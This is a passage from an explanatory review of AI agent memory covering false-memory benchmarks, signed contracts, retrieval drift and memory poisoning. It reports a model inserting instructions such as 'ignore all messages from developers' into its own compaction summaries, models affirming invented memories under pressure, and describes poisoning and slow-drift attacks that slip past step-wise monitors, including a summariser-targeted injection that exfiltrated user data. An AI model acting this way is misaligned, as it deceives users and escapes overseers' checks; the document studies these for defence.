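So far, the false claim has arrived after the true record. But the false line about 3 March may already be in the store when the user notices it and says, "I never told you that." An assistant trained to resist contradiction might then defend the fraudster's record and reject the user's correction. The more strongly an agent resists changes to its memory, the more an attacker gains by planting a false record early. Resistance could also stop an operator from fixing a badly chosen value or removing a permission the agent should never have had.

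One response is to make the agent's readiness to change depend on who authorises the change and how, not on how convincing the message sounds. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for robots that keep learning after deployment. Each robot has a written contract stating its purpose, what it may not do, its permissions, the structure of its memory and who may update it. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, identifies the contract.

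The robot may learn anything that stays within the contract, and the software logs what it learns. It cannot widen its own authority; someone must sign that change with the operator's key. Signing produces a new version of the contract with a new fingerprint, and both go on the record. If the change turns out to be bad, the operator can return to an earlier signed version.

A separate program enforces the contract by checking what each proposed action would do. For the invoice assistant, it could block any invoice with a new account number unless the user had signed the change. The false record could then remain in memory without redirecting a payment. The assistant could still tell the user "you asked for this on 3 March", because the contract limits what the assistant is authorised to do but does not check whether its memories are true.

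Qin and colleagues tested the checking step with 32 attempts to bypass it. A checker that looked only at the names of actions let 75% through, while one that traced what the actions affected let none through. This was a small software test with a restricted set of actions. No program can reliably predict the effects of every possible action, so the protection depends on the quality of the checker. The researchers also tried teaching models the rules directly. Small models became more cautious in general instead of learning the specific rule, and the rule did not change the choices of two leading models.

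A signing scheme also creates problems. Whoever holds the operator's key can change anything, so a stolen key is worse than a forged email. If the system asks for signatures too often, people will approve requests without reading them. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter signature for routine changes within limits agreed in advance. They acknowledge that nobody has yet run a single agent for its whole working life under such a scheme, and that they built the example system themselves. There also seems to be little research on reversing changes. By a rough count in *Always-On Agents*, only 27 of 435 surveyed items dealt with rollback, compared with 72 for authority.

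For a personal assistant, who signs a correction also matters. The operator should control the rule that payment details need confirmation, but the user shouldn't need the operator's permission to correct a false statement about herself. Her objection to the 3 March record should at least stop the assistant from acting on it, since pausing a change of account is easy to reverse and a payment to a stranger may not be. But moving her invoices to yet another account should require the stronger check.

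Finally, someone may sign a contract that contains an error. If the operator copied the account number incorrectly when setting up the assistant, the signature requirement will protect the wrong number as firmly as the right one. The user can have it corrected through a signed change if she notices the error and someone still has the key. Correcting the record will not recover payments that customers have already made.

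## Requests for memories the agent does not have

In the conflicts described so far, the memory store contained something about the disputed account. Suppose instead that it contains nothing about a change, and the user asks, "Remember when I told you to change the account? Which customers have you told?" She takes for granted an event that is missing from the assistant's records, so an assistant that simply answers accepts that the event happened. A plain assertion such as "As I told you in March, we're using the new account now" can have the same effect.

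Language models are good at continuing conversations that ask for memories they do not have. In *The Situated Identity Test*, He and Yu imagine an agent called Mara, whose profile describes a 30-year-old software engineer from Montana. Someone asks where Mara found the best matcha near the Kamo River when she lived in Japan. The underlying model can draw on general information about Kyoto to describe a charming tea shop in Mara's voice. The same profile could have behind it a recorded history in which Mara lived in Kyoto for three years or one in which she has never been to Asia, and in the second case the answer is a false memory.

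If the agent invents a memory and saves the conversation, the invented memory becomes a stored record. A weak denial such as "I don't remember that" can also mislead, because someone who had forgotten the event would say the same thing, and the user may conclude that it happened.

### Fiction, role-play and general knowledge

An agent can invent a past without deceiving anyone if the user has asked for fiction. "Write a scene in which a client tells her assistant to change banks" calls for made-up dialogue, and "Play my old bookkeeper and reminisce about our first tax return" calls for made-up memories that belong to a character. The agent can also draw on general knowledge to explain how businesses usually announce a new account, even if it has never helped with one. In each case, the agent goes wrong only if it claims the material as its own experience.

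He and Yu build this distinction into their test as three policies. Under the strictest, the agent may answer only from its recorded history and must otherwise say that it doesn't know. A second policy also lets the agent use general knowledge if it makes clear that this is not personal experience. The most permissive policy drops that requirement, but the agent still may not invent a personal memory.

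A user who says "Tell me about our first week working together" could be asking what the records show or inviting the assistant to make something up. The assistant should assume she is asking about the records unless she makes clear that she wants a story, because she might otherwise take an invented answer as fact. Memory summaries also need to preserve this distinction. If the agent plays a bookkeeper who reminisces about filing a tax return, and the summary leaves out that this was role-play, the agent will later remember the filing as a real event.

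### The profile-collision theorem

A short description of an agent leaves out most of its history, so many different histories can fit the same description. The profile-collision theorem of He and Yu shows that this limits how well an agent can answer questions about its past from the description alone.

Suppose two business owners use invoicing assistants with identical identity files. The first owner told her assistant on 3 March to change the account, and the second never did. Both assistants have complete logs. Each owner asks, "Did I tell you on 3 March to change the account?" The right answer is yes for the first owner and no for the second.

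An agent that sees only the identity file and the question has the same information in both cases. If it says yes 70% of the time, it will be right 70% of the time for the first owner and 30% for the second, an average of 50%. If it always says no, it will be right 0% of the time for the first owner and 100% for the second, also an average of 50%.

The general proof works the same way. Let H₁, ..., Hₘ be m histories that share the profile s, and let q be the question. Let Aᵢ be the set of answers that would be valid if Hᵢ were the agent's history. Assume that no answer is valid for two histories:

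Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

The agent chooses its answer, a, with probabilities that depend only on q and s. These probabilities are therefore the same whichever history is the real one. Let pᵢ be the probability that the answer falls in Aᵢ. The sets don't overlap, so a single answer can fall in at most one of them, and the probabilities add up:

p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₘ = P(a is in one of A₁, ..., Aₘ) ≤ 1

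Dividing both sides by m gives:

(p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₘ) / m ≤ 1/m

The left side is the agent's average chance of giving a valid answer across the m histories, which completes the proof. The limit is 50% for two histories and 10% for ten. The agent does worse than the limit if it sometimes gives an answer that is valid for none of the histories, for instance by inventing a different event or declining to answer.

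Nothing in the proof depends on the model's ability, so a better model cannot beat the limit. But the theorem does need three assumptions:

- The agent receives no information that distinguishes the histories. A different name or a single retrieved record could give the answer away.
- The question and the rest of the context are the same for every history.
- The valid answers exclude each other. If the scoring accepted "I have no record of that" for both owners, an agent could say it every time and score 100%.

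The theorem therefore doesn't apply to every agent with a persona. A detailed profile that mentioned the account change would be enough to answer this question. But an agent with a full memory store can be in the profile-only position if its search returns nothing relevant, because the profile is then the only history in the model's input.

Mathematically, the result is little more than the observation that nobody can do better than guess about something they have no information on. It is still worth proving because people can easily forget it when an agent sounds exactly like the right person.

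### False premises and pressure in SITBench

He and Yu designed the SITBench benchmark around the theorem. They plan 25 pairs of synthetic histories. The two histories in a pair have the same public profile (name, age, home region, occupation, education, interests and personality) at each of five points in time. Each history is to have 250 to 500 events and 200 probes, for a total of 10,000 probes.

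In 1,500 of these probes, someone asks about an event that the history contains. In another 1,500, someone asks about a plausible event that the history rules out, because it either contradicts a recorded fact or is missing from a part of the records declared complete. Some of these false events happened in the other history of the pair, so the agent can't dismiss them as out of character.

A further 1,250 probes put the agent under pressure to accept a false memory. They use five levels of pressure, which in the invoice case might look like this:

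| Level | Method | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presupposition | The user asks which customers know about the change, as if it had happened |
| 2 | Repetition | She repeats the claim |
| 3 | Invented earlier dialogue | She refers to a conversation that never took place |
| 4 | Authoritative correction | She says that the assistant's records are wrong and that she is correcting them |
| 5 | Reinforcement over several turns | She returns to the claim and builds on it throughout the conversation |

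To pass, the agent must not treat the false event as part of its own past, though it may remember that the user claimed it. For agents that can write to memory, the test also checks whether the false event persists after the conversation.

He and Yu define the false memory rate as the probability that an agent affirms a false premise about its past. In a test, this is:

false memory rate = false premises affirmed / false premises presented

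The false memory rate and the rejection score need not add up to 100%, because a vague answer counts as neither a false memory nor a denial. For example, an agent that faces 20 false premises, denies 12, affirms 3 and answers the other 5 vaguely has a false memory rate of 15% and a rejection score of 60%.

### The pilot on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5

So far, He and Yu have run only a pilot with two pairs of histories and 22 probes. They gave the probes to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in nine set-ups that differed in what the model could see. The next table gives the results for all but one of these, a control in which the model saw neither a profile nor a history. Each cell lists GPT-5.6 Sol first. Attribution is the share of probes on which the answer was valid for the agent's own history but not for the other history in the pair.

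| What the model saw | Attribution (10 probes) | Recall of real events (6) | Rejection of false premises (2) | Resistance to pressure (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 100% | 50% / 50% |
| Profile and instructions not to invent | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| Full history | 91.7% / 91.7% | 87.5% / 87.5% | 0% / 50% | 50% / 100% |
| Search results from the full history | 91.7% / 91.7% | 87.5% / 87.5% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 100% |
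| Search results up to the date in question | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| Structured record of the agent's past | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 50% / 100% |
| Structured record with notes on what it may use | 87.5% / 87.5% | 75% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| Only the relevant evidence, perfectly selected | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 50% / 100% |

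Attribution scores were 0% with a profile alone and between 87.5% and 100% with access to history. The two scores below 100%, 91.7% and 87.5%, are each consistent with a single failure in ten probes, because the scoring gives equal weight to each history rather than each probe. The gap is too wide to be chance, but it isn't surprising, since the profile didn't contain the answers.

Access to history didn't clearly help the models reject false premises. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected neither of the two false premises with its full history, but rejected one with only a profile. With two probes, one answer changes the score by 50 points, so these figures can't be used to rank the set-ups or the models. The pilot also had only two pressure probes for five levels of pressure, so it provides no evidence on which level works best.

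A model can score 0% on rejection without claiming to remember both events, because "I don't know" can also fail when the records settle the question. He and Yu don't publish a false memory rate for the pilot, but they describe one clear case. Under pressure, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed attending a 2018 genetics symposium in Chicago that never took place, even though it had been given exactly the relevant evidence.

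Claude Opus 5 made a different mistake with the same perfectly selected evidence. The policy allowed only recorded knowledge, but the model explained some biochemistry that its assigned identity had never learned and claimed medical and doctoral training. The biochemistry may well have been correct, but the model presented general knowledge as part of a personal history.

The full benchmark may give different results. He and Yu plan to have three people independently check 1,000 scored answers, but they haven't done this yet. All the pilot's scores depend on the pattern-matching program, whose accuracy on free-form answers is unknown.

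### Did the profile-only models invent memories?

The pilot doesn't establish that models with only a profile make up their pasts, even though they scored 0% on attribution. If a pet is called Milo in one history and Luna in the other, a model fails the question whether it invents a pet called Biscuit or admits it doesn't know the pet's name.

Invented answers and refusals both count as matching neither history. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's profile-only answers matched neither, as did 91.7% to 100% of Claude Opus 5's. The rest, which could be a single answer from Claude, matched the wrong history. He and Yu don't report how many answers were inventions and how many were refusals.

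There are hints of both. With only a profile, Claude rejected both false premises and recalled no real events, as one would expect from a model that declines to discuss its past. One of the profile-only set-ups also told the models not to invent autobiographical events. But each model claimed personal knowledge without support on one of the two probes designed to detect such claims. He and Yu kept the answers, so someone could settle the matter by reading them.

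Research on older models provides more direct evidence that models go along with false memories. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents misuse what they know about a user, includes 200 questions about plausible but false versions of users' memories. Another model scored each answer from 0 (complete acceptance of the false memory) to 100 (complete resistance). The table compares agents with no stored memories with agents using one of four memory systems.

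| Model | No memory | With a memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |

Even with no memory, three of the four models scored below 40 and tended to agree with the user. Adding a memory system lowered resistance in every case. One reason may be that the systems returned memories even when none were relevant, and the models gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. For example, if the assistant retrieves a real conversation about bank accounts, a false claim about changing accounts may seem consistent with it.

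Hu and colleagues used single messages and synthetic questions, and newer models may resist false memories better. Their scores are averages on a scale, so a score of 26 doesn't mean that the agent rejected 26% of the false memories.

A made-up answer can also come from a false entry in the agent's memory. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on contaminated memory, uses a model to check whether a made-up answer can be traced to a stored entry. In the paper, an entry can be wrong because the memory system fabricated it or exaggerated something the user said, for example into "User has anxiety disorder." In either case, telling the answering model not to invent anything may not help, since the model is repeating what is in its memory.

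### Unanswerable questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Two widely used memory benchmarks also include questions with false premises. One is LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024), which tests recall of long conversations between two people. Some of its questions are about events that the conversations never mention, and the right response is to point this out or decline to answer. In the version described in *Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026), 442 of the 1,813 questions about ten conversations are of this kind.

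*LongMemEval*, a benchmark by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), tests memory of conversations between a user and an assistant. They define abstention as recognising that the user never mentioned the requested information and answering "I don't know". They rewrote 30 of the benchmark's 500 questions with false premises. The conversations behind each question total about 115,000 tokens (word fragments) in the shorter version and 1.5 million in the longer one, so the agent has to establish that something is missing from a great deal of text.

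A model grades the answers, and Wu and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. *ENGRAM* (2025), a paper on a memory system, scores abstention as a right or wrong decision rather than by how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, which makes sense because there are many ways to say that one doesn't know.

There are only 30 such questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points of the abstention score but 0.2 points of the overall score. An agent that never abstains could still get 94% overall. Readers concerned about false memories therefore need the abstention score separately. It is easy to calculate because the benchmark marks the rewritten questions in their identifiers, as *DeferMem* (2026) notes.

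These benchmarks are milder than SITBench's pressure probes. Their questions contain a mistaken premise, but nobody argues with the agent when it declines to answer. LongMemEval also accepts "I don't know" as an answer, whereas SITBench may require the agent to deny the event if the records rule it out.

### Synthius-Mem's 99.55%

The best LoCoMo result on false premises reported here comes from Synthius-Mem, a commercial memory system. Gadzhiev and Kislov, who work for the company behind it, report that it answered only 2 of the 442 questions incorrectly, a score of 99.55%. The system extracts facts about each person and sorts them into categories such as biography, work and social circle. If a search finds no matching fact, the empty result indicates to the model that the premise may be false. A similarity search provides no such signal because it always returns the closest memories, even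 if they are irrelevant.

This explanation is plausible, but there are good reasons to be cautious about the score. GPT-4.1-mini both answered the questions and graded the answers. The paper also contradicts itself. One passage gives a different figure, 99.9%, for the same score, and the paper says that no competing system reports results on false premises, although its own table includes one for A-MEM.

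Gadzhiev and Kislov designed the system to discard minor details, and it answered only 57.66% of questions about such details correctly. An empty search may therefore mean only that the system discarded a passing remark, such as a single mention of a new account. The test can't expose this weakness because a refusal or a hedge counts as correct when the premise is false, so it doesn't measure whether the system can tell a discarded event from one that never happened.

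### Why refusing everything can score well

An agent that answers every question with "I have no record of that" would score 100% on a test in which every question has a false premise, but it would be useless as a memory. Gadzhiev and Kislov compared Synthius-Mem with four simpler methods on the same questions, and two of those methods behaved much like this agent. One kept a running summary of the conversation plus its latest part, and the other kept only the last 20 turns.

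The next table shows each method's scores on questions with false premises and on all other questions. The second column comes from the published scores, and the third is calculated from the overall scores and the number of questions. The last column is the average of the second and third.

| Method | False premises | Other questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthius-Mem | 99.55% | 93% | 96% |
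| Entire conversation in context | 87.8% | 85% | 86% |
| Similarity search | 95.9% | 45% | 71% |
| Last 20 turns only | 96.5% | 10% | 53% |
| Running summary | 97.7% | 5% | 52% |
| Refusing everything (hypothetical) | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The running summary did better on false premises than the method that had the entire conversation, but only because it had lost nearly everything and usually declined to answer. About 85% of its correct answers were refusals of false premises. Synthius-Mem did well in both columns, so blanket refusal can't explain its score. Part of its lead over the other methods may come from the model used to answer the questions, which was GPT-4.1-mini for Synthius-Mem and Gemini 3 Flash for the others.

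The same problem affects attempts to make agents more cautious. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or compressing retrieved memories before the model answered. The methods that most reduced misuse of memories, with gains of up to 20%, often made the agent worse at answering ordinary LoCoMo questions, by up to 8.5%. These gains cover all the kinds of misuse in their benchmark, including irrelevant and repetitive use of memories, so they don't show how much the methods helped against false memories.

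Averaging the two scores exposes blanket refusal, but an agent might still recognise false premises from their wording. A stricter test uses the same question with two histories, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. This is the m = 2 case of the profile-collision theorem. An agent that ignores its records gives the same answers in both cases, so it can't average more than 50%, whether it always agrees, always refuses or guesses.

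The test can be made stricter still by giving credit only when the agent gets both questions right. An agent that always refuses then scores 0%. If it refuses at random with probability r, whatever the question, and answers correctly whenever it doesn't refuse, its chance of getting both right is:

r × (1 − r) ≤ 1/4

The best it can do is 25%, by refusing half the time. An agent that uses its records properly could get 100%.

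He and Yu plan a similar approach for the full SITBench. When they test whether agents respect the limits of what they have learned, they intend to give equal weight to things the agent has learned and things it hasn't, so an agent can't raise its score by abstaining more often.

An operator could build such pairs from the invoice assistant's own memory by copying the store, deleting the record of an instruction from one copy, and asking the assistant with each copy about that instruction. She would also have to delete every summary and later note that mentions the instruction from the edited copy, because the assistant could otherwise still answer correctly from those. For questions about payment details, she should also include instructions that the user gave but mentioned only briefly. If she asked only about instructions the user never gave, an assistant that had discarded the brief ones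 would appear careful.

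## Retrieval drift

Retrieval drift is the change over time in what an agent recalls for the same question, but the term has no settled definition, and researchers use similar terms for other things. *DriftGuard* (2026) looks for memory drift by estimating how much each retrieved record contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, lists "objective drifting" among its attack families. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues use "identity drift" for one of the failures that follow when a simulated person loses coherence over a long run. A claim to have reduced drift may therefore concern an agent's records, actions, goals or persona.

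Not every change is a fault. If the user changes banks, the answer to "Which account do I use?" ought to change too. "What did I say about my account on 3 March?" is a better test, because the correct answer stays the same unless new evidence about that day turns up. Even if the assistant's early records were accurate, four mechanisms can lead it to misreport them later:

- **Crowding out:** the true records are still in the store, but newer ones outrank them in the search.
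- **Wear:** repeated consolidation drops a detail or changes the meaning.
- **Staleness:** the record stays the same while the world changes, and the agent presents old information as current.
- **Leakage:** the agent uses what it learned later to describe an earlier time.

### Crowding out true records

A memory system that searches by meaning converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ER-MIA*, define the search roughly like this:

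retrieved(q) = the k stored records m with the highest cos(φ(q), φ(m))

Here q is the question, φ is the program that produces embeddings, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is close to 1 for texts with similar subjects and wording. The score doesn't depend on a text's truth, date or source. A note that the user changed her account and a note that she didn't can have almost the same score.

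Suppose the search has three slots (k = 3). In April, three true records about 3 March score 0.71, 0.68 and 0.66 and fill all of them. By December, the assistant has written three newer notes that score 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70. The order is now:

0.74 (new), 0.72 (new), 0.71 (true), 0.70 (new), 0.68 (true), 0.66 (true)

Only the first three reach the model, so the true records have lost two slots without being edited or deleted. The new notes could be routine rather than hostile, recording invoices sent to the new account without mentioning what the user said on 3 March.

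Doubling the slots to six would bring back all three true records but also let in the third new note. If the software could trace the new notes to a single source, it could limit them to one shared slot, and the model would receive the records scoring 0.74, 0.71 and 0.68. This requires reliable provenance, which current systems mostly lack.

Piehl and colleagues simulated an attacker who deliberately crowds a memory with hostile records. They added these records to A-Mem and Mem0, then asked questions from LoCoMo, leaving out those with false premises. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The table gives the drop in F1, relative to a clean memory, for the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

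| What the added records contain | A-Mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| A denial that any information on the subject exists | 13.9% | 72.9% |
| A contradiction of the true record | 10.1% | 50.1% |
| The true record with its words shuffled | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| A false answer to one particular question | 40.2% | 44.1% |

The shuffled records are the best evidence for crowding out, because they contain no coherent false claim. On Mem0, the 38.4% drop probably came from useless text displacing useful text, distracting the model, or both. Denials did the most damage on Mem0. An assistant misled by denials would tell the user that it had no information about her account, rather than invent some.

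Retrieving more records didn't solve the problem. With ten retrieval slots, Mem0 returned at least one hostile record for 98% to 99.8% of questions, depending on the attack, and with thirty it did so for practically all of them. The extra slots helped slightly when the memory was clean, but the damage from contradictions grew from 52% of the clean F1 score to 59%.

These results come from weak systems. Mem0 with Llama 3.2 scored 23.6 out of 100 before any attack. With the larger GPT-oss-20B, A-Mem lost less than 5% of its score to denials and contradictions, but Mem0 still lost more than half. One false answer per question cut F1 by 40% to 52% across both memory systems and all three models that Piehl and colleagues tested. However, an attacker must know the question in advance to write such an answer, and must know what was in past conversations to imitate true records.

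A model may retrieve a false record and still disregard it. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an attacker, which learned to plant credible memories that ranked high in the search. But the target agent could look facts up with tools, and it often gave the true value from the authoritative source despite seeing the false memory. For the invoice assistant, that source could be a protected account field.

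Crowding can also work against an attacker. In MemoryDojo, poison had much less effect on memories that already held about 50 conversations, probably in part because genuine records competed with it for retrieval. A large memory therefore doesn't clearly favor either the attacker or the defender.

### Wear through repeated consolidation

An agent that condenses its notes every few weeks may rewrite the same record many times. Suppose that each rewriting independently preserves a given detail with probability 0.97. After twenty rewritings, the probability that the detail survives is:

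0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

A summariser that loses 3% of the remaining details each time it rewrites its notes will have lost nearly half of them after twenty rewritings. If an assistant rewrites its notes weekly at that rate, about 21% of the original details will remain after a year (0.97⁵²). For a detail to have a 90% chance of surviving twenty rewritings, each rewriting would have to preserve it about 99.5% of the time.

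The 0.97 is illustrative, and real losses are unlikely to be independent. A summariser may always keep account numbers but regularly drop qualifications such as "she hasn't decided yet". If half the details survive every rewriting and the other half survive each one with probability 0.94, the average for a single rewriting is still 0.97. After twenty rewritings, about 65% of all details remain, including all of the first half but only 29% of the second. That total is higher than if every detail had a 0.97 chance of surviving each rewriting, yet most of the qualifications may be gone.

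Losing a qualification can reverse the practical meaning of a record. Here is one way the assistant's notes could change:

1. The user asked whether to change the account and hasn't decided.
2. The user asked whether to change the account.
3. The user asked about changing the account.
4. The user asked to change the account.

Each line except the last is a reasonable shortening of the one before it. Line 3 is still accurate, but it could describe either a question or a request, and line 4 states the wrong one. A reviewer who compares line 4 only with line 3 could easily approve it, but one who compares it with line 1 would see the error immediately.

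### Summaries that carry hostile text forward

Consolidation can also bring hostile text into a new context. Unit 42 demonstrated this with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. When a session ends, the service uses a model to summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions, then adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can set it to keep memories for up to 365 days.

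In the demonstration, the user gave the assistant a link to a malicious web page containing hidden text. The assistant read the page but behaved normally for the rest of the session, because the attacker had aimed the text at the summariser. The summary then included the attacker's instructions alongside the user's real goals. When the user returned days later to book another trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent her information to the attacker's server without telling her.

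Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts but left the optional Guardrails protection off. Amazon replied that turning on Guardrails with the policy against prompt attacks protects effectively, and Unit 42 agrees that built-in features can block this specific attack. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but Unit 42 doesn't report how often it does.

An agent's summary can contain hostile instructions even without an attacker. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a post by the AI consultancy Convective, describes a report by OpenAI's alignment team (updated 16 September 2026) on an unreleased model that worked on long tasks during training. When its context window filled up, the model wrote a summary from which a fresh context continued, a step known as compaction. It occasionally added its own instructions to these summaries.

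One summary contained an order to ignore all messages from developers, and another assigned a persona free of the usual restrictions. The model ignored both in the fresh context. A third summary limited the answer to 30 words and prohibited tool use, and the model obeyed it, giving a short refusal on a medical research task. Convective concludes that a filter for obvious attacks would have caught the two harmless summaries and missed the damaging one. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the finding by Dash and colleagues that detectors catch fewer plausible statements than overt commands.

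According to Convective, OpenAI calls the behaviour extremely rare, attributes it partly to a bug in how summaries ended, and found no cases in the final training run. Monitoring caught the behaviour because it covered the summaries. An operator who logs only final answers and tool calls would have no record of the text that caused the refusal.

### Old facts as current, and later facts as early

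Staleness is the one mechanism in which the agent's recall stays the same when it should change. If the user really moved her invoicing in March, the January record of her old account is still accurate as history but should no longer guide the next invoice. The search may still rank that record first, because it closely matches the question and the ranking formula doesn't include dates. A year of invoices naming the old account makes this worse, because they fill search result slots that could have gone to the single record of the change.

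Leakage is the opposite error, in which an agent treats later information as something it knew earlier. Suppose the user asks in December why the February invoices named the old account. The assistant retrieves the record of the March change and replies, "I'm sorry, I overlooked your new account." The apology is mistaken because nobody had told the assistant about the new account until 3 March. For this reason, SITBench includes questions about what an agent knew at a given time.

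A false apology could do harm if the assistant saves it as a lesson or reissues invoices that were correct. Consolidation can make the error permanent. A summary might merge two statements that were true when the assistant wrote them, "sent the February invoices" and "the user's account is the new one", into "sent the February invoices with the new account."

### Slow drift across 2,614 simulated attacks

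Attackers can also imitate gradual change. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The colleague describes the work in an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff. The study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT.

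The researchers examined four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. They tracked the agent's behaviour throughout each attack instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks on individual steps because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

For the invoice assistant, slow drift might turn "confirm every new account by phone" into "confirm by phone or email", then "confirm if anything looks unusual", and finally "no confirmation needed for regular customers". Someone who reviews each edit separately might approve all of them, but would be much less likely to approve the complete change from a mandatory call to no check.

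In the study, risk also didn't always rise steadily. An agent could look more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before the attack took effect. In a hypothetical example, a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.6 rates four steps at 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. It raises no alarm until the last step, when the harm may already have happened. A reviewer who saw the drop to 0.3 might also conclude that the earlier concern was unfounded.

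The case for testing whole sequences is strong, but the two articles don't show how well such testing works. Neither names the models, gives success rates for the four types, or mentions harmless sequences for comparison. A developer would need harmless sequences to measure how often a monitor mistakes ordinary learning for an attack. As iXBT points out, simulated attacks also can't show how common real ones are.

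AgentLAB supports the broader concern with 644 test cases in 28 tool-use environments. Most of the agents tested were vulnerable. However, the cases cover five attack families, including memory poisoning and hijacking of the user's intent, so the total doesn't measure drift.

Some patterns are visible only across several steps. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) reports one in agents that use visible memory calls to look up where to send information. A successful attack required the agent to recall a fact from memory and then send an email, a sequence that was rare in sessions where no data leaked. Flagging this sequence could work well for an agent that seldom emails anything it remembers. But an invoice assistant recalls an account and sends an email as part of its normal work, so it would constantly trigger false alarms.

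### Measurements of identity drift

An agent's description of itself can also change as its memory grows. To address this, Platnick and colleagues store a simulated person's beliefs, traits and values in a knowledge graph (a network of linked statements), separate from the memory of events. The agent queries the graph before each decision, so relevant parts of its identity reach the context even if recent events would otherwise crowd them out.

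In a simulated mayoral election, agents with the graph recalled their identities better by the fourth timestep than ordinary agents did, with every model tested. With the graph, the simulation also converged 19% faster using GPT-4o and 58% faster using GPT-4o mini. The recall result bears directly on drift, but four steps are a short history compared with a year of work. Faster convergence may be useful in a simulation, but it isn't evidence that the agents maintained their identities.

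PAI-Bench's grades for keeping an identity over time don't separately measure the loss of stored information, because the software reloaded the identity file for each conversation.

*Remembering More, Risking More* measured a related change in office assistants, using eight memory designs in three scenarios. Its method separates the effect of accumulating memory from the effect of changes in the incoming work. The same agent, working on the same data, had substantially different safety results as its memory grew. This shows why a test on an agent's first day is a poor guide to its behaviour months later, although the study counted safety violations and didn't measure loss of identity.

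The length of an agent's history may also affect which memory system works best. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a long-term evaluation of agent memory, reports a "tenure crossover" in the rankings of memory designs. An operator who chooses a system after a week's trial should therefore test it again with a much longer history.

### Filtering by time

The most direct remedy for leakage is to filter records by time before ranking them. For a question about what the agent knew at time T, the software should search only records that entered memory by T. For a question about what was true at T, it should search records whose period of validity includes T.

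These filters need separate dates for when a change happened and when the assistant learned of it. If the bookkeeper tells the assistant on 5 May that the account changed on 3 March, her message helps answer which account the user had in April, but not what the assistant knew in April. Software that stores only one date for the message will get one of these questions wrong.

Scoring newer records higher is a cruder approach. It helps with "Which account should I use now?" but makes "Which account did I use in January?" harder to answer. A filter also cannot separate information that a summary has already combined. If a June summary covers January through June, the software must either exclude it when answering questions about February or risk using information from after February.

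The SITBench pilot offers slight support for filtering. Restricting the search to the date in question improved recall of real events for both models, but the pilot was so small that one more correct answer from each could explain the gain. A time filter also doesn't exclude a false record with a plausible date.

### A fixed identity record

Reloading the same identity record in every session protects the agent's name, values and rules from gradual change. Convective similarly recommends that after every compaction, the agent reread its original instruction files and get the state of its task from the system that manages the task. Convective's rules allow summaries to contain facts but not instructions about how to behave.

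That distinction is hard to apply to the invoice example. "The user wants invoices paid into the new account" is a statement of fact, but an assistant that accepts it as true will follow it like a rule. Convective's advice to record events instead of conclusions helps more, because a record such as "The user asked about the account on 3 March; see the chat log" gives the assistant something to check before it changes a payment.

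An agent also can't use a fixed identity record to answer questions about the past. The record could preserve the rule that new accounts need confirmation while the agent gradually loses every memory of 3 March. ID-RAG's graph is dynamic, so it could acquire errors if the software updates it from bad evidence.

### Keeping the originals

The best protection against gradual loss of detail is to keep the original conversation and write each new summary from it. In the earlier example, losses compounded because each summary was written from the previous one. If the software uses the original each time, a detail has the same 97% chance of appearing in the twentieth summary as in the first. A later summary can also restore a detail that an earlier one omitted.

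Rereading a year of conversations for every summary would take a lot of compute. An assistant could use less by linking each summary to its source passages and reopening them only before an important action. For example, it could rely on its summary for the user's preferred greeting but reread the original message before changing her account. Without the links, it would have to search for the original among all its newer notes and might not find it.

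Originals preserve hostile text as faithfully as genuine text, so the agent should treat them as evidence of what someone wrote, not as instructions. They also hold more private information than summaries do. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that summarising substantially reduced how much private information an attacker could extract, with only a small loss of personalisation. Including originals in the agent's ordinary search would lose some of that protection, so a reasonable compromise is to keep them in a separate archive that the agent opens only through links.

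### Asking the same questions again

Operators can detect drift by asking the same questions at intervals and comparing each answer with the first one as well as the most recent one, because slow drift may produce only a small difference each time. They should also save which records each search returned. If an answer is still right but two of its three supporting records have disappeared from the results, that is an early warning of drift.

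A random selection of questions is good at finding widespread damage. If drift has affected 5% of records, twenty randomly chosen ones will include at least one affected record with probability:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

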